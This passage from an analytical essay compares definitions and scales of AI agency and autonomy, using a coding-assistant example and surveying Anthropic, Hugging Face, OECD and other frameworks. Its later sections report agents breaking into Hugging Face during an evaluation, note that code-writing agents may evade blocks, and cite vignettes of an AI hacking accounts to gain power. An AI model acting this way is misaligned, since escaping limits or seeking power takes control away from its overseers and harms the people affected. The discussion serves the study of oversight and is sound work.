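When each affects the other, as with a connected thermostat, it is unclear which one produced the correlation. For these cases they define a causal version, which requires knowing how the parts of the system interact.

Even this does not deal with effects that depend on the system and its environment together. Suppose a button toggles a lamp, and someone presses it at random in half of all seconds. If we know whether she pressed it, we can predict the lamp's next state exactly from its present one, so A₀ is one bit. If we don't know, the present state doesn't help us predict the next one, so A* is zero. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that in cases like this we cannot attribute the result to the system or the environment alone.

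A causal measure also depends on more than behaviour. Albantakis found that the causal version of A_m varied considerably between networks that evolved for the same task, and concluded that two systems can behave the same way but differ widely in autonomy. Russell and Norvig's lookup table leads to a similar conclusion.

### Agents without autonomy

Dennett, Orseau and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues offer accounts of agency, and only Bertschinger and colleagues set out to measure autonomy. Boden introduced the journal issue that included their proposal and warned readers not to expect all its clarifications of autonomy to be consistent. An account of agency and an account of autonomy can differ even more, as the following cases show.

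| System | Orseau and colleagues: is it an agent? | Kenton and colleagues: is it an agent? | Bertschinger and colleagues: how autonomous is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disconnected thermostat with one threshold | Probably not | No | 0 bits |
| AlphaGo's policy network after training | Probably | Not without its training process | 0 bits if it remembers nothing between moves |
| A clock with only an hour hand, in a sealed room | Probably not | No | About 3.58 bits |
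| A mouse that learns where the cheese is | Probably | Yes | It depends on what the mouse remembers |

If the clock's hand moves one hour at each step and nothing else in the room shows the time, the clock scores log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits. Its present position then completely determines its next one. The clock is independent of its surroundings, but it has no goal and makes no decisions, so the measure captures at most one part of self-direction.

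A trained policy with some memory could also score above zero. Ingel and colleagues measure a system's autonomy after stopping its learning, and Kenton and colleagues would generally say that a policy that has stopped learning is not an agent. Conversely, a system can be an agent on either account of agency while pursuing a goal that somebody else installed. Orseau and colleagues' calculation would give the triangle the same score whether the triangle or a programmer had chosen the magenta balloon, so the score cannot show whether the goal is the triangle's own.

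### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

Franklin and Graesser said that a system is an agent only relative to an environment. For example, a robot that cannot see in the dark is not an agent there. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that agency also depends on choices made by the person describing the system. According to the paper, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to pursue that goal. The paper argues that applying each of these conditions requires the person to make a choice first.

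The paper illustrates the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When someone holds a stick, we may treat the stick as part of the person or of the surroundings. The paper's point about the source of action relies on Kenton and colleagues, who accept that their results depend on which variables a researcher includes. If we left the cheese out of the model of the mouse, their method would label the mouse's position as its goal.

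Any behaviour fits some goal, so we also have to choose which goals count. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count. The ordinary thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but not its rule. The self-correcting thermostat changes its short rule, but not its long rule.

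This would not surprise the researchers whose proposals it affects. Orseau and colleagues subtitled their paper "A Relative Definition of Agency", and Bertschinger and colleagues say their analysis raises doubts about the division between system and environment that they had assumed. The frame-dependence argument adds the claim that no better definition could avoid such choices.

The argument gives people good reason to state their choices, but it doesn't show that every judgement about agency depends on them. The paper claims that plausible frames disagree about the source of action in some cases and about adaptation in many, but those frames could still agree about a person or a falling stone. Evidence can also outweigh an observer's starting point. Someone who initially gave the triangle only a 1% chance of being an agent, but otherwise used Orseau and colleagues' descriptions, would be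 about 90% sure it was one after seeing it go straight to the magenta balloon.

The choice of frame need not be arbitrary either, though the paper repeatedly calls it that. The paper leaves open how to choose a frame, but mentions predictive or explanatory power, in the spirit of Dennett, as a possible principle. Often the reason for asking whether something is an agent is enough to settle the choice. Suppose a householder is about to replace her air conditioner with a heater and wants to know whether her thermostat will correct itself. Its designer won't be there to help, so she should draw the boundary around the device and consider the change she is about to make. In that frame, only a self-correcting thermostat counts as an agent. A historian who wants to know why thermostats suit the machines they control has good reason to include the designer, and can call the larger system an agent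 without contradicting the householder.

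## Applying the definitions to language-model agents

Companies that build agents on language models mostly define them by who decides what happens next. They seldom ask whether an agent's goals are its own, because a user normally supplies the goal in a written request. Some companies ask whether the model or the developer picks the next step, while others ask how much the user has to do. These two criteria can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

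### What companies call an agent

In his blog post *Building effective agents*, Willison complains that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. He praises an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic for stating its definition and keeping to it.

That guide, Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, divides "agentic systems" into workflows and agents. The two versions of the coding assistant differ in the same way. In agents, models direct their own processes and use of tools, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". The word "how" limits that control to the means, so this is what Castelfranchi calls executive autonomy.

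*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, contrasts Anthropic's definition with OpenAI's: "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Unlike Anthropic's, OpenAI's definition mentions a principal, but it doesn't specify who chooses the steps. On its own, it covers a workflow that fixes a bug while the user does something else. Anthropic's definition excludes that workflow, but it would cover a computer virus that used a language model to plan its own spread and worked for nobody.

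The difference can affect users of these products. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users hesitated to instruct an agent because they could not tell how far it would go. Neither company's sentence would have helped them much, because neither covers when the agent will stop and ask.

Anthropic's boundary between workflows and agents is less sharp than its definitions suggest. It classes the "orchestrator-workers" pattern as a workflow, even though one model breaks the task into parts that the developer hasn't listed in advance, gives them to other models and combines their results. A developer can therefore fix the outline of a process and still leave a model much to decide within it.

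In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system built on a language model as an agent only if it has an agent loop. They grant that chess engines and rule-based automation also have such loops, so the loop alone cannot be what is new about language-model agents. In their account, the new feature is how many different tasks one model can handle.

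### One bug, two builds

The coding assistant illustrates the difference between workflows and agent loops. Suppose an online shop's invoices show the wrong date for customers in Australia. A user reports the bug and names the file that prints the invoices, but the fault is in another file that converts times between time zones. The shop also uses that second file to schedule deliveries.

| Step | Workflow: the developer chose each step in advance | Agent loop: the model chooses each step as it goes |
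|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code fetches the invoice file | The model runs the tests, and one for Australian dates fails |
| 2 | The model writes a correction that adds a day to the date | It searches for the code that sets the date |
| 3 | The code puts the correction into the file | It opens the time-zone file, which the report never mentioned |
| 4 | The code runs the tests, and one for British dates fails | It edits the time-zone file |
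| 5 | The code sends the user the correction and the test results | It runs the tests again, and one for delivery times fails |
| 6 | | It revises its edit, and all the tests pass |
| 7 | | It tells the user what it changed and stops |

The same model could do well in one column and badly in the other. The workflow doesn't give the model the time-zone file or report that its correction broke the British invoices, because the developer didn't include a step for either. The developer could add a step that sends failed tests back to the model, but would then have to decide how many retries to allow and which other files to include. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or write down a fixed path.

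The model "chooses" a step by producing text that names a tool and the inputs to give it. The software around the model, which Reid and colleagues call a harness, turns this text into an action and returns the outcome to the model. The developer therefore keeps control even in the agent loop. The developer decides which tools exist and how many steps the model may take, and can make the harness pause for approval.

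A developer can also change what the model does without choosing any of its steps. While building a coding agent, Anthropic's engineers found that it made mistakes when it gave a file's location relative to the folder it was working in. They changed the tool to accept only full locations, which stopped the mistakes while still letting the model decide which files to open.

Anthropic warns that agents are more expensive to run and that their errors can compound. If each step had a 99% chance of being right and nothing caught the mistakes, all 20 steps of a task would be right only about 82% of the time. In the example, the tests catch a mistake at step 5, and Reid and colleagues say that this kind of quick check makes programming unusually suitable for agents. In legal work, where a qualified person has to judge the result, a model could take many steps in the wrong direction before anyone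 noticed.

### The two builds under the older definitions

| Question | Workflow | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin and Graesser: does it act over time? | Only for one pass through a fixed list | Until it judges the work finished or reaches a limit |
| Weiss: does its behaviour depend on its experience? | Only on the report and the file | On everything it has found during the task |
| Castelfranchi: does it choose the means to its goal? | Only the content of the correction | Yes, within the tools and limits it has |
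| Luck and d'Inverno: does it generate goals from its own motivations? | No | No, on the most natural reading |
| Barber and Martin: what is its share of the decision if nobody has to approve it? | 1 | 1 |

Franklin and Graesser's feedback condition does not separate the two builds. The workflow's correction changes the test results it then reads, so its output affects its input, although it has no way to use what it reads. Continuity does not reliably separate them either, because a developer could put the workflow in a permanent loop, like the payroll program, without giving the model any more control over the steps.

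Weiss's experience criterion works better. When a test for delivery times fails in the agent loop, the model's next action probably depends on whether it has just edited the time-zone file. The failed test is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from the model's record of what it has done. Unless the developer adds a memory, this record lasts only as long as the task, and the assistant will start the next bug report without its earlier work on the shop's code to draw on, whereas a spell checker that learns will still have last month's rejected corrections stored.

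Neither build has much claim to goals of its own. The assistant works towards correcting the invoices because the user asked. In the loop, the model also forms goals such as finding where the date is set, but Covrigaru and Lindsay would call these subgoals, which any problem-solving program has. One could argue that training has given the model something like a standing desire to be helpful, which leads it to adopt each user's goal. It would then resemble Franklin and Graesser's agent whose only drive is to obey George. The model in the workflow would have the same desire, so this could not explain the difference between the two builds.

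Barber and Martin's measure gives both builds the same score because, as with the payroll program, it leaves out whoever fixed the steps in advance. Anthropic's distinction is useful because it does count the developer. Under the mandate definition both builds are delegated, since somebody can withdraw the task. A behavioural test like Kenton and colleagues' would favour the loop, because the model can change course when an edit does not have the expected effect.

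### Reading autonomy from the code

If an agent's autonomy depends on which decisions the developer has left to the model, we should be able to determine it by reading the program. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a scale suited to this, because it illustrates each level with a line or two of code.

| What the model does | Their name for the system | What people still control |
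|---|---|---|
| It has no effect on the order of steps | Simple processor | Everything |
| It picks between paths | Router | How the program carries out each function |
| It picks a function and its inputs | Tool call | What functions the program carries out |
| It decides whether to continue and what to do next | Multi-step agent | What functions exist |
| It writes new code and runs it | Fully autonomous agent | Nothing |

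The sample code for the router is an "if" statement that depends on the model's answer, and the code for the multi-step agent is a loop that continues while a condition holds. An inspector could look for places where the model's output determines which line runs next. The coding workflow has none, so it is a simple processor, while the agent loop is at least a multi-step agent.

The top level of the scale is hard to apply. Its sample code creates a program from the user's request and then executes it. The coding workflow does almost the same, since the model writes a correction and the code runs it in the tests. The workflow would therefore be at the bottom of the scale for control over the steps and at the top for writing code. Mitchell and colleagues avoid this conflict in their text by defining full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". But an inspector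 then has to establish what the constraints are and whether they hold, which the two-line sample cannot show.

Tools make inspection harder still. A tool that lets the model run any command on the computer may take one line of code, but it gives the model more freedom than a hundred narrower tools. So an inspector would have to read the computer's permissions as well as the agent's code.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mentions code inspection as a preliminary check that takes little effort and avoids the risks of running the agent, but says that it does not capture how the user and the agent interact. For example, the code may require a person to approve each change, but inspecting it will not show whether she reads the changes before approving them.

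### Five roles for the user

In the same paper, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer has designed it to operate without user involvement. They describe five levels, each defined by the user's role. Their example is an agent that researches the economic effects of AI, but the levels fit the coding assistant equally well.

| Level | The user's role | How the coding assistant would work |
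|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the repair and asks for help with particular lines |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share out the work, and the user can edit anything or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The assistant plans and does the repair but regularly asks for advice, and the user sends comments |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential |
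| 5 | Observer | The user can read a log and switch the assistant off, but cannot redirect it |

The model and tools can be the same at every level, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that a developer can make separately from decisions about capability. They don't deny that capability influences autonomy, but they argue that a very capable agent can still have to consult its user before each action. The early Mars rovers were in a similar position.

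They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that runs all day in the background, doing large numbers of sums without supervision, has a high degree of autonomy. But if its only tool is a calculator, it has little agency because it can do so little. An agent that has many tools but asks for feedback before using them has more agency and less autonomy. A company that assessed only how closely people supervised its agents would worry more about the first agent, although the second could do far more damage through a single mistake that a person approved.

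By this definition, the coding workflow can be more autonomous than the agent loop. The workflow needs nothing more from the user once she has submitted a report, while a loop might consult her about its plan and again about its edits. Feng and colleagues describe a level 5 agent as one that plans and makes its own decisions, which the workflow does not do, but their definition of autonomy does not require planning. Anthropic's distinction gives the reverse order because it concerns how decisions are divided between the model and the developer, not between the model and the user. In Castelfranchi's terms, the workflow is more autonomous from the user, and the loop is more autonomous from the developer.

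Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent can operate. They give a good reason not to treat the levels as a measure of danger. An agent that can earn money entirely by itself is at level 5, and one that needs a user to approve the final step is at level 4, but if approval takes one click, the risks are similar.

The paper's proposed test of an agent's level is less convincing. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the tasks with approvals, then with advice, and so on, until the agent reaches the required success rate. This finds the least help the agent needs, which depends on both its ability and its design, although the paper set out to separate the two. Suppose the required rate is 80%, and a developer releases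 a coding assistant that gives the user no way to intervene but repairs only 60% of bugs. The assistant is at level 5 by design, but it fails the level 5 test.

### Scales that disagree

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as one of four dimensions of an agent, along with efficacy (its effect on its environment), the complexity of its goals, and the generality of its skills. Their autonomy scale, adapted from one for self-driving cars, runs from 0, where a system can act only as its principal dictates, to 5, where it performs all tasks without oversight or control.

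Their profiles show why they rate agents on more than one dimension. They give a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy and 4 for efficacy, because it drives without human control and its mistakes can be irreversible. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because its actions affect only the game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, gets 3 for both when it has tools.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put both AlphaGo and Claude at autonomy level 3, which is odd. AlphaGo is at 3 because people have to start and end its games and deal with technical faults, though nobody helps it choose a move. The scale seems to measure generality again, since a system that automates one task is at level 1 and one that automates a range of tasks is at level 2. A thermostat could be at level 1 because it has a single task, or at level 5 because it performs every task it has without oversight.

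They put the ability to generate new goals at the top of the scale for goal complexity and leave it out of the scale for autonomy. Their framework therefore treats what Luck and d'Inverno called autonomy as a kind of sophistication. This lets one describe an agent that nobody supervises but that never sets itself a goal, such as the calculator agent, without deciding whether it is "really" autonomous.

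Lassiter and Bent compare this scale and Feng and colleagues' scale with others, including one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). At the OECD's four levels, a system only makes recommendations, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. Suppose the coding assistant edits and tests a private copy of the shop's software by itself, but needs the user's approval to merge its changes into the version that customers use.

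| Scale | The assistant's level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 | The user approves consequential actions |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 | It does most tasks alone but needs input for critical decisions |
| OECD, for merging | Second lowest of four | It acts only if a person approves |
| OECD, for editing the private copy | Highest of four | It acts with no human involvement |
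| Mitchell and colleagues | Fourth or highest of five | It directs its own steps, and it writes and runs code |

A label such as "level 4 agent" therefore means little without the name of the scale. The OECD's levels seem the most useful to someone deciding how to set up this assistant, because they can apply to one action at a time. With them, she can see that she has kept control of the one step that affects customers.

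All of these levels describe an arrangement. Lassiter and Bent also report a way to measure what happens in use, the human intervention rate. If h is 1 for a task in which a person had to step in and 0 for any other, and there are N tasks, then

intervention rate = (sum of h over all tasks) / N

One can measure intervention by the share of tasks in which a person intervenes or by the number of interventions per step. If an assistant repairs ten bugs in 200 steps and a person intervenes four times, on two of the bugs, the first rate is 2/10, or 0.2, and the second is 4/200, or 0.02. Both rates would be zero if the user had the right to intervene but never did. However, they count a routine approval the same as a rescue, and a low rate may mean that the assistant works well, that it rarely has to ask, or that nobody is watching.

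### Official definitions

Official definitions differ too. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology, links autonomy to a system's ability to change its own goal or intended domain of use, while the EU's AI Act links it to independence from human involvement.

The coding assistant in an agent loop has a fair amount of autonomy in the Act's sense but hardly any in the standard's. To qualify under the standard, it might have to decide for itself to work on the shop's prices instead of its invoices. The standard's sense is close to goal autonomy, so by that definition most products sold as autonomous agents are only automated. The Act's sense allows for degrees and covers far more systems, including the coding workflow, which gets from the report to the result without a person in between.

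### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They collected descriptions of agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and listed 14 values that agents might affect. They then considered how giving agents more control would affect each value. They expect both benefits and risks to grow for five of the values, including efficiency and assistance to users, but find only growing risks for the other nine, including safety, security and privacy.

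Mitchell and colleagues argue against the highest level of autonomy because developers can prevent less there than at lower levels. At the lower levels, developers control the code that an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that can write and run any code may find a way round the block that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit that would justify this risk, since semi-autonomous agents can do much of the same work. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and only cross-checking by people revealed the error.

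The argument from prevention is the strongest part of the case. The survey of values supports the case less well, because it consists of reasoned judgements rather than measurements of how often agents cause harm at each level. The missile example shows the value of a human check when one error could kill millions, but it has little bearing on an agent that tidies private photographs.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel agree that full autonomy is generally undesirable because the principal loses control. They make an exception if an agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned (roughly, that it reliably does what people intend). Feng and colleagues make a similar exception for agents in closed environments. They add that users may sometimes make results worse, for instance when the information is too complex for them to follow.

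Some of this disagreement is about what words mean. Suppose a coding assistant works on a copy of the shop's software, on a computer with no network connection, and the user cannot redirect it. Feng and colleagues could place it at level 5. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that the isolated computer is a predefined constraint, so the assistant is not fully autonomous and they do not object to it. Even a level 5 agent has an off-switch, which satisfies Mitchell and colleagues' demand that people always keep some control.

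The remaining disagreement is about how far to rely on containment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. An agent can therefore act outside its designed limits. The exception for contained agents is sound in principle, but a developer who relies on it has to show that the agent cannot get out, which is harder than showing that it was designed to stay contained.

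### Whom people hold responsible

If an agent chooses its own steps and something goes wrong, people have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to the agent and how much to its user. Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people make this judgment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, using short fictional stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. Participants from the UK and US rated how much each party caused the loss and how much blame it deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

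The main experiment had three versions of the story. In the first, the user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the second, the user asked only for money, and the AI decided to hack the accounts. In the third, the AI set out to gain power, concluded that money would help, and decided to get it by hacking.

| What the AI chose | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
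|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The goal and the means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants held the user more responsible when the AI only followed orders, and the AI more responsible when it chose the means. Letting the AI choose the goal as well did not significantly change how much they thought each party had caused the loss. This suggests that people care more about who chose the harmful step than about who set the goal, which would favour definitions based on control over the next step.

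The user's ratings may instead have fallen mainly because she no longer intended any harm. She orders a crime in the first version but makes an innocent request in the second, so her conduct changes along with the AI's autonomy. A fairer test would vary how much the AI decided for itself while keeping the user's request equally innocent or equally criminal. The comparison between the second and third versions comes closer to this, and it showed no such difference. The reporting also has a small flaw, since the three groups add up to 162 people but Carro and Lagnado say they recruited 159.

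A further experiment swapped the roles. When an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts, participants rated the person at about 92 for causing the loss and the AI below 30. When a user had asked an AI to make money and the AI had made the same decision, the AI scored 79.5 and the user 50.9. Participants also considered the person the greater cause when the AI explicitly ordered the hacking and the person carried it out. They seem to have assumed that a person can always refuse, and to have been less sure that an AI can.

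Another experiment added the company that developed the AI to the story. In one version, the company skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger, the user asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack the accounts. Participants rated the company and the AI about equally as causes of the loss. Adding the company reduced the responsibility they assigned to the user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. Giving an agent more freedom is therefore unlikely to make the public hold the agent responsible instead of its developer.
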